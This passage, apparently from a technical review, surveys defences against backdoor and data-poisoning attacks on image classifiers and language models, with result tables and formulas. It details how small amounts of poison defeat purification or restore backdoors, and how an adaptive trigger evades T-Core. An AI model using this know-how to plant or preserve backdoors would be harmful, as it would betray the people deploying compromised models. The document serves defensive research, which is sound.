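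Chen and colleagues' GTSRB results fit this. CLP did well against both invisible attacks, but it left Blended with an ASR of 85% and reduced accuracy to 18% on Smooth and 1% on WaNet. Results for Blended vary, though, as Hashemifar and colleagues included that attack in their CIFAR-10 tests, where CLP's average ASR was low. A defender with no images couldn't tell which outcome they had. Even ten labelled images would reveal a fall in accuracy from 98% to 1%, so a few are worth finding for checking if the method itself doesn't need any.

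In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also purify a model without training data, and they make it smaller at the same time. Their method relies on differences in how sensitive a network's weights are to triggers at the level of matrix rank, the number of independent components that make up a layer's weights. They report better results than earlier defences. Both methods replace clean data with an assumption about how a backdoor changes the weights.

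### Clean and backdoored reference models

A defender can make some backdoors to see what they look like in the weights, rather than assuming it. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for large language models with a method called ProtoPurify. Like Fine-mixing, ProtoPurify needs the clean pretrained model that the suspect model came from.

The defender takes that base model and trains it twice on the same public dataset with the same settings, once with a known attack and once without. Subtracting the clean model's weights from the backdoored model's leaves mostly the effect of the attack. The defender repeats this for several attacks and datasets, then averages the differences for each dataset to get "prototypes".

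For a suspect model, the defender selects the prototype that best matches its change from the base model. The match is usually weak in the early layers and jumps at some point, so the method leaves the layers before the jump alone. In later layers it splits each weight change into independent components,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \lambda_i\,a_i b_i^{T}$$

and multiplies $\lambda_i$ by $1-\alpha$ for components that align closely with the prototype. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 1 gave the best balance between removal and accuracy.

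On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, this reduced the ASR of a BadNets attack on Llama3-8B from 100% to 9.3%, and accuracy from 95.4% to 92.5%. Vanilla fine-tuning left an ASR of 24.7% and reduced accuracy to 77.4%. ASR was below 10% in only 16 of the 40 classification results, although the abstract of *Plato's Form* says that ProtoPurify brings it below that level. The average ASR was about 10% for Llama3-8B and 14% for Mistral-7B, and the highest was 33.1%.

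The clean half of each pair is essential. When the prototype was built only from the backdoored models' change from the base, it also contained what the models had learned about the task, so accuracy on emotion recognition fell below 25% for every attack. On SST-2, ASR stayed between 46% and 74%.

For the classification tests, the researchers excluded prototypes built from the dataset under test, but they don't mention excluding those built from the same type of attack. A stricter test used prototypes from classification tasks to purify chat models. On Llama3-8B, ASR for three attacks fell from 59.5%, 80% and 99% to between 6.5% and 8.5%.

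ProtoPurify needs a trusted base model, public data and a collection of known attacks. Building the prototypes takes many training runs, but the defender can reuse them to purify any suspect model with the same architecture, which takes five to ten minutes per model. Like Fine-mixing, it can't help if the base model was poisoned.

### Repairing the poisoned training set

A person who trained the model on someone else's data can also use the poisoned training set. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* uses the backdoored model to correct that set, without knowing which samples the attacker altered. Its method, DiSP, works on models that answer questions about an image by filling in a fully masked response.

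These models divide the image into pieces called tokens. For each training image, DiSP estimates how much hiding each token would change the model's first prediction of the response. It hides the most influential 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model, and has the model write a new response. If the image contains a trigger, hiding those tokens usually disrupts it, so the new response is normal. The defender then fine-tunes the model on the complete images with the new responses.

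In the main tests, the attacker made the model refuse to answer, insert a fixed phrase or call a dog a boat. DiSP reduced ASR from at least 90% to 1.5% or less for all three attacks on both models tested, with almost no loss of ordinary performance. Choosing carefully which tokens to hide was necessary, since hiding random ones left ASR at 88% or more. DiSP also cut ASR from 93% to 0.5% for a Blended trigger that covered the whole image.

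The paper compared DiSP with an ideal filter that removes every poisoned sample and trains on the rest. For the refusal and phrase attacks, this left about 800 clean samples from the model's own training set. On LLaDA-V, one of the two models, training on those samples left ASR at 95% for refusals and 74.5% for the inserted phrase, while DiSP left 1% and 0.5%. DiSP kept the triggered images and gave them normal responses, so the model had direct examples of how to behave when the trigger is present, which an ordinary clean set lacks. But someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use DiSP, because it needs the poisoned training data.

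## What happens when the clean set contains poisoned samples?

A few poisoned images in the clean set can make purification fail. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested two methods on a GTSRB traffic-sign model with a BadNets backdoor, using a clean set of 1,000 images. Without a defence, the ASR was 97.43%. I-BAU cut it to 12.58% when the whole set was clean, but only to 81.82% when eight of the 1,000 images were poisoned. Neural Cleanse cut it to 18.83% with a clean set and to 62.67% with 30 poisoned images.

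The contamination rates were therefore 0.8% for I-BAU and 3% for Neural Cleanse. This experiment used only one contaminated set for each method, so it doesn't show the rate at which either begins to fail. Fewer than eight poisoned images might also defeat I-BAU.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew the 1,000 images at random from the poisoned training set, as a defender with no other source might. They used five attacks on GTSRB. The table gives ASR in per cent.

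| Attack | No defence | Neural Cleanse, clean set | Neural Cleanse, random draw | I-BAU, clean set | I-BAU, random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.43 | 18.83 | 62.67 | 12.58 | 96.55 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.37 | 19.21 | 71.34 | 7.28 | 98.04 |
| Trojan square | 98.90 | 18.34 | 68.78 | 5.30 | 93.78 |
| Invisible, L2 | 98.36 | 16.78 | 59.06 | 18.82 | 93.29 |
| Invisible, L0 | 98.11 | 16.33 | 61.32 | 12.82 | 98.78 |

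I-BAU had almost no effect when the clean set was drawn at random. At the 5% poisoning rate given for BadNets, that set would contain about 50 poisoned images. But the Neural Cleanse result for BadNets is identical to the earlier result with 30 poisoned images, so both may come from the same run.

Detection methods that rely on a clean set failed too. When one of the 100 images in the clean set was poisoned, a frequency-based detector caught only 3.11% of poisoned samples, down from 99.95%. According to the paper's abstract, a poisoning rate of "less than 1%" is dangerous for all the defences it tested, but only the I-BAU test used a rate that low.

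### How poisoned images teach the trigger again

A poisoned image in the clean set carries the trigger and the target label, just as it did in the original training set. Training on it strengthens the association the defender is trying to remove.

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse try to weaken this association by adding an imitation trigger to some of the clean images and training the model to label them correctly. Zeng and colleagues, three of whom also developed I-BAU, explain that I-BAU adds the imitation to fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so a few poisoned images can more easily outweigh the ones with the imitation trigger.

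The toy classifier from earlier shows how the two kinds of sample compete. It started out giving a triggered bird a 99.75% probability of being an airplane, because the trigger's weight $w_2$ was high. Suppose the defender now trains it on $u$ triggered birds with the correct label and $k$ poisoned ones with the label "airplane". If $p$ is the probability of "airplane" for these images, the total gradient on $w_2$ is

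$$u\,p - k\,(1-p)$$

The first term lowers the weight and the second raises it. At the start, each correctly labelled bird contributes 0.9975 and each poisoned one only 0.0025, so the backdoor begins to fade. As $p$ falls, the poisoned images push back harder, and the two sides balance at

$$p = \frac{k}{k+u}$$

With eight poisoned images, eight unlearning samples would leave the probability at 50%. Reducing it to 10% would take 72 samples, and reducing it to 1% would take 792.

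A real network can do worse than this formula predicts. The defender has only an imitation of the trigger, so the network may learn to ignore the imitation while still responding to the real trigger in the poisoned images.

Results for a different method fit the idea that the number of unlearning samples matters. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a defence, PBE, that can start from images drawn at random from the poisoned training data. The defender perturbs each image so that the backdoored model misclassifies it, then trains the model on the perturbed images with their original labels. In a backdoored model, these perturbations tend to produce features similar to those of the trigger, so almost every image becomes an unlearning sample. The defender then uses the partly purified model to choose cleaner images for the next round.

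*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested PBE on CIFAR-10 with a random 10% of the training data. PBE reduced the attack success rate of BadNets from 100% to 3.41%. In a test with 500 poisoned images, its selection step caught 455. If the other 45 remained in a set of about 4,500 images, the contamination rate was still about 1%, higher than the rate at which I-BAU failed. But unlearning samples would have outnumbered poisoned ones by about 100 to one. The comparison with I-BAU is loose, because the datasets differ and PBE can also replace images from the rest of the training data.

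Niu and colleagues' own method, PUD, adds a second filter and caught 499 of the 500. It also uses the poisoned images it finds, because they are examples of the real trigger. It reverses the usual training step on these images so that the model becomes less likely to give them the target label. Adding this step to PBE cut the Blended attack's success rate from 1.15% to 0.48%.

### How little it takes to bring a backdoor back

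A purified model can regain its backdoor from a small number of poisoned samples. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) took models purified with ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST and a trigger-reconstruction method, and trained them for five more epochs. The original attacks had used thousands of poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, the additional training used 1,000 images, including five poisoned images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for Label-Consistent.

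ASR rose again after every purification method. The average recovery was about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST, while models that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training. The Blended results may slightly overstate the recovery, because Min and colleagues tested that trigger at twice the strength used in training.

Models purified with images that carried the real trigger and the correct labels kept a low ASR even after the extra training. A triggered image in the clean set is therefore harmful because of its wrong label, and with the correct label it would be the best purification data a defender could have. Clean-label attacks are an exception, because their poisoned images belong to the target class and already have the correct label.

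Weight measurements also suggest that purification leaves much of a backdoor in place. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a backdoor in models that answer questions about images depends on a few directions in the weight update. Removing those directions brought ASR to nearly zero. Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP each left at least 93% of the update's squared size along those directions.

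Min and colleagues introduced the poisoned images after purification, when no defence was active. Their result is still relevant to a contaminated clean set because some defences, such as Fine-Pruning, end with ordinary fine-tuning on that set. If the set contains poisoned images, this last step closely resembles the training that restored the backdoors.

### The chance of drawing a set without poison

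If an attacker has poisoned a share $p$ of the data and a defender draws $n$ samples at random, the chance that none of them is poisoned is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance in per cent for several sizes of clean set.

| Poisoning rate | 10 samples | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| 0.1% | 99.0 | 95.1 | 60.6 | 36.8 | 8.2 |
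| 1% | 90.4 | 60.5 | 0.7 | 0.004 | almost 0 |

The formula treats each draw as independent. For 2,500 images drawn from 50,000 at a 0.1% poisoning rate, the exact chance is slightly lower, about 7.7%.

A randomly drawn set large enough to preserve accuracy is therefore likely to contain poison. With SAU on CIFAR-10, 2,500 images kept the accuracy loss small, but at a 0.1% poisoning rate, a random draw of that size has only an 8% chance of being clean. A draw of 50 images has a 95% chance, but purifying with only 50 badly damaged the model. Checking every image could improve these odds, but larger sets take more work to check.

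Even a very low poisoning rate matters for large models. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images from the web, by buying expired domains. PAR, the defence for CLIP, used 250,000 clean pairs. If 0.01% of the source data were poisoned, a random sample that size would contain 25 poisoned pairs on average.

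A set with some poisoned images may still be usable. I-BAU was tested with a single contaminated set, and it failed with eight poisoned images. A random draw of 1,000 images contains at least eight about 78% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate, 13% of the time at 0.5%, and about one time in 100,000 at 0.1%. Defenders need to know how many poisoned images a method can tolerate, and the I-BAU test doesn't show that.

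It also matters whether the harm depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the set. A larger random draw contains more poisoned images but, on average, the same share of them. In the toy example, the outcome depends on the ratio of poisoned images to unlearning samples. If a method turns a fixed share of the clean set into unlearning samples, that ratio doesn't worsen as the set grows. A larger set would then be more predictable, since a single poisoned image makes up 2% of a set of 50. If the number of unlearning samples is fixed, every additional poisoned image makes removing the backdoor harder. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the size of the set and the number of poisoned images separately.

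The defender probably wouldn't notice the contamination by looking at accuracy. If eight of 1,000 held-out images are poisoned, a model that keeps the backdoor can get all eight "right", while a fully purified model will get most of them "wrong". This would make the purified model look up to 0.8 percentage points less accurate and encourage the defender to choose settings that remove less of the backdoor.

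### Untested methods

There seem to be no published tests of vanilla fine-tuning, NAD, ANP, SAU or FST with a contaminated clean set. Niu and colleagues compared PUD with fine-tuning, NAD and ANP, but gave those methods completely clean sets. Han and colleagues argued in 2026 that contamination breaks defences of this kind, but they still relied on Zeng and colleagues' experiment as evidence. The direct evidence on I-BAU and Neural Cleanse covers five attacks but only one dataset.

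Vanilla fine-tuning should be vulnerable because it has no unlearning samples. In the toy classifier, weight decay alone would eventually disable the trigger if the data were clean. But if 0.8% of the samples were poisoned birds, their gradient would balance the decay when the trigger's weight was about 4.8. The weight would settle there, and the classifier would still give a triggered bird a 70% probability of being an airplane.

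D3 uses the clean set to limit how much accuracy the model loses. Poisoned images would count towards that limit, so removing the backdoor would look like damage to the model. If a purified model gave the target label a probability of 1% on eight poisoned images out of 1,000, they would add about 0.04 to the average loss. That could stop D3 from removing the backdoor if the limit is strict enough. SAU may cope better because, like PBE, it perturbs each image separately.

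Some defences can tolerate contamination. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a method that trains a new model on poisoned data, starting with ten trusted images per class. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the backdoor and kept accuracy above 91% when one to three of the 100 trusted images were poisoned. The method uses these images mainly to start the training, so the result doesn't show that a finished model could be purified with a set that is 3% poisoned.

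### Attacks on the clean set itself

An attacker who knows how a defender chooses the clean set can try to get poisoned images into it. Zeng and colleagues tried this against their own selection algorithm on CIFAR-10. They added noise to the poisoned images to make the algorithm rate them as clean, but the 1,000 images it chose still included no poisoned ones. The noise also reduced the attack success rate of Narcissus, one of the two backdoor attacks they tested, from 100% to below 10%. The result for the other attack, BadNets, is more informative because its success rate stayed at about 90%.

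Poisoning half of the target class worked better. For BadNets, the selected set then contained about 27 poisoned images in 1,000, a little over half as many as a random draw. Zeng and colleagues consider this attack impractical because an attacker would have to control so much of the data. But on CIFAR-10, a dirty-label attack at BackdoorBench's usual 10% poisoning rate already puts the trigger on about half of the images with the target label.

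## How can a defender find data clean enough to use?

A defender could get a clean set by having people check every image. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. For each of 16 attacks, the researchers made a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of it. A different group of three annotators checked each set, looking at each image with its label and deciding whether it was clean and correctly labelled.

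The annotators did fairly well when the attacker had changed labels. They missed 8.3% of images that had only a wrong label and about 10.8% of the poisoned images in ten dirty-label backdoor attacks. In five clean-label attacks, they missed more than 86% of the poisoned images, which is hardly better than the 90% they would have missed by rejecting a tenth of the images at random. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

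If an attacker has poisoned a share $p$ of the images, and inspectors miss a share $m$ of the poisoned ones and reject a share $r$ of the clean ones, the contamination rate of the accepted set is

$$c=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

In a set of 900 clean and 100 poisoned images, about 818 clean ones pass the inspection. With a dirty-label attack, about 11 poisoned images also pass, or 1.3% of all the images that pass. With a clean-label attack, about 86 do, or 9.5%, which is almost the same as the 10% before the inspection.

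A rate of 1.3% is higher than the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. If only 1% of the images were poisoned to begin with, the same error rates would leave about one poisoned dirty-label image in 1,000. A second inspection by someone who made independent mistakes would reduce the 11 missed images to about one, but people probably tend to miss the same difficult images. For clean-label attacks, even an independent second inspection would leave a contamination rate of about 9%.

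CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and people might recognise triggers more easily in larger pictures. Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

Careful checking is also slow. Han and colleagues argue that a quick look is useless against clean-label attacks, and that the effort needed to check images properly grows in proportion to their number. At one minute per image, one person would need about 42 hours to check a 5% set for CIFAR-10 and more than 1,000 hours for a 5% set for ImageNet-1K.

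### Outlier scores

A defender who has the poisoned training set can look for a clean subset inside it. This should be easier than finding all the poison, because the defender needs only a small part of the data and can discard anything doubtful. Zeng and colleagues tried five automatic scores on CIFAR-10, each time keeping the 100 least suspicious images in every class:

- Class-mean distance is how far an image's pixels are from the average image of its class.
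- Reconstruction distance replaces that average with an image reconstructed from a model trained on the whole poisoned set.
- Spectral filtering measures how far an image's features lie along the direction in which features vary most.
- Early loss treats images that the model learns unusually fast as suspicious.
- Self-influence estimates how strongly each image affects the training loss.

The table shows how much poison each selection contained, as a percentage of the amount in a random selection. A figure above 100 means the selection contained more poison than a random one.

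| Score | Label-Consistent | Narcissus | BadNets | Blended | LF | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean distance | 20 | 100 | 111 | 18 | 9 | 105 |
| Reconstruction distance | 83 | 1,000 | 114 | 123 | 135 | 120 |
| Spectral filtering | 167 | 60 | 72 | 65 | 68 | 48 |
| Early loss | 80 | 180 | 99 | 161 | 135 | 84 |
| Self-influence | 0 | 117 | 89 | 36 | 29 | 108 |

Every score did worse than chance against at least one attack. The figure of 1,000 means all 100 images chosen from the target class were poisoned, since Narcissus had poisoned 10% of that class. The image reconstructed from the backdoored model probably contained a pattern similar to the backdoor's trigger.

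A filter can beat random selection and still let through too many poisoned images. Spectral filtering did best of the five methods against BadNets, which had poisoned a third of the target class, but 24 of the 1,000 images it selected were still poisoned. I-BAU had failed on GTSRB with eight poisoned images.

Loss is an unreliable way to find clean images because a poisoned image can have a high or low loss, depending on the attack and how long the model has trained. In *PAD-FT*, Xu, Gu and Sakurai (2024) keep the images with the lowest loss in the backdoored model because the model is confident about their labels. But a backdoored model is usually confident about poisoned images too. They used 2,500 of these images to limit unusually strong signals inside the network and to fine-tune its last layer. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, this cut Blended's ASR from 99.76% to 6.56%, but accuracy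 fell by ten points. They don't report how many of the chosen images were poisoned. As they enlarged the set, ASR first fell and then rose, which they attribute to more poisoned images entering the set.

### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues' own algorithm, Meta-Sift, is based on the idea that a model trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones. Suppose that some of the images labelled "airplane" are really birds with a white square. If the defender splits the dataset in two and these birds end up in both parts, a model trained on the first part learns the trigger and does well on the second. If they are all in the second part, the model has never seen the trigger and classifies them as birds, so its loss on that part is high. The defender therefore looks for the split that gives the highest loss:

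$$\max_{B}\sum_{i\notin B}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*(B)}(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{j\in B}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)$$

Here $B$ is the part used for training. It must contain at least half of the dataset, with the same number of images from each class. Without the minimum size, $B$ could be the poisoned part instead of the clean one, because a model trained on poisoned images would also do badly on clean ones.

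Solving this exactly would mean training a model on every possible split, so Meta-Sift approximates it:

1. Each image gets a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1 instead of belonging to one part. It counts as $v_i$ of an image in training and $1-v_i$ of an image in testing. Gradient steps can then adjust the split gradually.
2. A small network with 100 nodes converts each image's current loss into its weight. Adjusting this network is much easier than adjusting 50,000 separate weights.
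3. A classifier trains on the whole dataset for one epoch with every weight set to 1. During a second epoch, the algorithm makes a trial update to the classifier on each batch, uses the result to adjust the weighting network, and then updates the classifier with the new weights.
4. The defender repeats the training five times with different random seeds. Each of the five trained pairs of networks rates the images after random cropping, rotation, flipping and blurring. The defender averages the ratings and keeps the highest-rated images in each class.

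The random changes in the last step help because a clean image should keep a high rating more consistently than a poisoned one. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack, the largest poison-free selection had 5,170 images when the method used five runs with random changes, but only 280 without the changes. One run gave 1,550 images, and ten runs gave 5,330.

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images at a time from CIFAR-10, GTSRB, a dataset of faces and three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They tested up to twelve attacks on each, and none of the selections contained a poisoned image. On CIFAR-10, this remained true when they poisoned between 1% and 40% of the target class. The five runs took less than ten minutes in total.

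The purity of larger selections depends more on the attack. On GTSRB, Meta-Sift separated nearly all of the clean images from BadNets poison, but against Narcissus its precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. That is still 5% of the dataset, the conventional size of a clean set. Sifting all of ImageNet-1K ten classes at a time would take 100 rounds, or about 17 hours at the speed Zeng and colleagues report. It would produce 100,000 images, though they tested only three ten-class subsets.

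The sifted images also worked well for purification. Over five attacks on GTSRB, I-BAU left an average attack success rate of 6.7% with 1,000 sifted images and 11.4% with 1,000 images known to be clean. Neural Cleanse left averages of 16.4% with sifted images and 17.9% with known clean ones. Zeng and colleagues suspect that sifted images are harder to misclassify by accident, which makes the search for a trigger more accurate.

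They give no accuracy figures for these purified models. Images that keep a high rating after cropping and blurring may be unusually easy, and a set of easy images could preserve accuracy less well. The sifted images also come from the model's own training data, which Wei and colleagues found less effective than new images against some backdoors.

### How Meta-Sift can fail

Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned images are a minority, so it failed when half of the target class was poisoned. Zeng and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to control 200 million of CLIP's training pairs to break this assumption.

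Breaking it for a classifier can take far less poisoned data, because it applies to each class separately. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 images per class, so adding the trigger and the target label to 1,300 images from other classes would be enough. That is a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

Later work found that Meta-Sift can also fail when poisoned images are a minority. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the case where users download a pretrained image encoder and train only a few final layers on their own labelled images. They had Meta-Sift select 1% of a CIFAR-10 training set in which 30% of the target class was poisoned. Of the images it chose from the target class, 48 of 50 were poisoned under the SIG attack and 68 of 71 under the Blended attack.

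This may be because Zhang and colleagues trained only the final layers, whereas Zeng and colleagues trained whole networks. With the encoder fixed, the final layers can only recombine features that it already extracts, and Zhang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned images were then much harder to tell apart.

### Growing a clean set from a few seeds

Zhang and colleagues propose Trusted Core Bootstrapping, or T-Core, which starts with a very small selection of images and enlarges it. To choose the first images, or seeds, the defender looks at how the images of each class cluster in several layers of the network, and keeps only those that are in the largest cluster in every one of these layers. The defender then ranks these images by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer and share their label, and takes the top 1% of each class.

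The seeds were all clean in 212 of 225 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. Most of the failures were on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers whose pictures often include parts of neighbouring digits.

To enlarge the set, the defender trains the model on the remaining untrusted data together with the seeds, which are deliberately mislabeled. The wrong labels interfere with what the model has learned about ordinary images but have less effect on the backdoor. The untrusted images with the highest loss are then likely to be clean, so the defender adds them to the set and repeats the process.

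This works well for small sets but less well for larger ones. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the target class poisoned, a random choice of 5,000 images would contain about 125 poisoned ones. T-Core's 5,000 images contained at most two under any attack tested, and its 10,000 images at most seven. At 25,000 images, half of the dataset, the worst case was 387, or 1.5%. On the much smaller STL-10 dataset, the worst case was 3.3%. Both rates are higher than Zhang and colleagues report, since they put contamination below 1% when the set covers half of the dataset.

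T-Core next uses this set to find parts of the encoder that seem trustworthy, retrains the rest, and keeps adding images as the model improves. Stopping in time is important. With the Blended attack, stopping at 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images, and the final ASR was 5.9%. Stopping at 95% let in 88 poisoned images, less than 0.2% of the data used, and the final ASR was 79.38%.

A defender who can train only the final layers may get little use from even a perfectly clean set. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a Blended backdoor under this limit, using FT-SAM and I-BAU with a truly clean set a tenth the size of the GTSRB training set. Accuracy fell from 81% to 22% with FT-SAM and to 17% with I-BAU. T-Core's training procedure, also limited to the final layers, kept accuracy at 78%.

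An attacker who knows how T-Core chooses seeds can get around it. Zhang and colleagues designed a trigger that makes images produce nearly the same signals in each layer as the target class's seeds. When the trigger could change each pixel by up to 12 of 255 brightness levels, four poisoned images became seeds and the final ASR was 21.49%. With a limit of 16 levels, 38 became seeds and the ASR was 92.52%. This attacker also had access to the encoder and the user's dataset.

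### Checking labels with CLIP

A defender can check labels automatically with a model that has never seen the suspect dataset. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use CLIP for this. They calculate two losses for each image $x$ with label $y$:

$$s_{\text{CLIP}}=-\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y\mid x),\qquad s_{\text{model}}=-\log p_{\text{model}}(y\mid x)$$

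A high $s_{\text{CLIP}}$ means that CLIP assigns the label a low probability, as expected for a poisoned image in a dirty-label attack. The second loss, $s_{\text{model}}$, is the suspect model's loss after five epochs of training. A low $s_{\text{model}}$ may mean that a trigger has made the image unusually easy to learn, which is how the method catches clean-label attacks. The defender discards the 20% of images with the highest $s_{\text{CLIP}}$ and the 20% with the lowest $s_{\text{model}}$. PAD-FT instead keeps the images with the lowest loss under the suspect model.

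About 70% of the dataset remains. Xu and colleagues tested four purification methods on CIFAR-10 with this split set and with a truly clean set of 5% of the dataset, at a poisoning rate of 5%. The fixed triggers were BadNets and Blended, and the varying triggers included SSBA, WaNet and Input-aware. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

| Method | Fixed triggers, 5% clean | Fixed triggers, split set | Varying triggers, 5% clean | Varying triggers, split set |
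|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 92.1 / 21.7 | 93.3 / 18.2 | 92.8 / 30.9 | 94.0 / 25.2 |
| Mode connectivity repair | 92.6 / 51.1 | 91.0 / 1.4 | 72.6 / 47.9 | 87.6 / 24.3 |
| I-BAU | 86.4 / 16.5 | 90.7 / 25.7 | 90.5 / 30.3 | 91.8 / 6.2 |
| ANP | 85.3 / 21.4 | 86.6 / 18.8 | 87.2 / 1.1 | 85.7 / 0.6 |

ASR was lower with the split set in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was I-BAU against fixed triggers, possibly because some poison remained in the split set. But the split set had about 35,000 images and the clean set only 2,500, and Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this difference. The result shows that a defender can make up for less certain data by using much more of it, but not that 2,500 split images would work as well as 2,500 clean ones.

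CLIP also has to be reasonably accurate on the task. Xu and colleagues tested their complete defence, which retrains the model on the split set and unlearns the suspected poison, on 17 datasets. It failed most clearly on SVHN, where one attack with a varying trigger kept an ASR of 100%. CLIP's accuracy there was only 13.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits. On Tiny ImageNet, the defence still worked after they added noise that reduced CLIP's accuracy to 7.5%, but that is 15 times better than guessing among 200 classes.

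If CLIP is itself backdoored, it could match poisoned images to the attacker's labels. In one test, Xu and colleagues backdoored CLIP with the same BadNets trigger and target label as the suspect model, and the defence still reduced ASR to 0.1%. It identified the poisoned images by the suspect model's low loss on them. The loss check might miss poisoned images that the model learns slowly.

### Examples of the poison

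Han and colleagues argue that a few confirmed examples of poison are more useful than a large set presumed clean. Their method, SAGE, needs only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on CIFAR-100 measures how similar each remaining image is to these examples, and the method then estimates the probability that it is poisoned:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j}e^{\tau\,\text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

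The sums run over the 22 examples, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest examples dominate. The defender discards every image with an estimate of at least 0.5. Because clean examples outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, an image must be noticeably closer to the poisoned pair to be discarded. If its similarity is $a$ to both poisoned examples and $b$ to all the clean ones, the defender discards it when $a-b\ge\ln(10)/\tau$. With $\tau$ at 13, the required gap is 0.18, where similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

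Han and colleagues tested only clean-label attacks. Three of these had no trigger and aimed to make the model misclassify one particular image. SAGE discarded fewer than 1,000 images, including, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned ones. At most about 0.04% of the remaining data was poisoned, so a random sample of 2,500 images from it would contain about one poisoned image.

It was less effective against backdoors. A new model trained on the filtered data had an ASR of 13.1% for Narcissus, down from 91.2%, and between 27.2% and 46.2% for three attacks that select the most useful images to poison. Enough poison evidently remained for the backdoors to partly survive. Han and colleagues did not try the filtered data as a clean set for purification.

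The class balance of the clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly discarded about 200 clean images when the examples included the same number from each class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample.

To assemble the 22 verified images SAGE needs, the defender has to find two poisoned ones. In the backdoor tests, 1% of the training set was poisoned, so a perfect inspector choosing images at random would have to check about 200 on average. An inspector who missed 86% of the poison, like Zeng and colleagues' annotators, would have to check more than 1,400 and would wrongly flag about 130 clean images. SAGE therefore depends on a more reliable way to confirm poison, such as a forensic investigation after an attack. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if one of the "clean" examples is poisoned.

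### What each method has to trust

| Method | What the defender needs | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human inspection | Images from any source | People can recognise the poison |
| Meta-Sift | The poisoned training set | Most images in every class are clean |
| T-Core | The poisoned training set and the encoder | Most images in every class are clean, and poisoned ones don't behave like typical clean ones in every layer |
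| CLIP-guided separation | The poisoned training set, a model trained on it, and CLIP | CLIP can do the task, or the poison is unusually easy to learn |
| SAGE | The poisoned training set, other images to train a similarity network, and verified examples | The verification is correct, and the remaining poison resembles the examples |

A defender who has downloaded a finished model without its training data can use only human inspection. They would have to collect new images, and an attacker who doesn't control the new source can't poison those images.

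A defender who has the training data could run Meta-Sift first and then have people check the images it selects. Against dirty-label attacks, the inspectors would probably catch most of the poison that Meta-Sift missed. They would add little protection against clean-label attacks such as Narcissus, which people can hardly see and which also limited how many images Meta-Sift could safely select.
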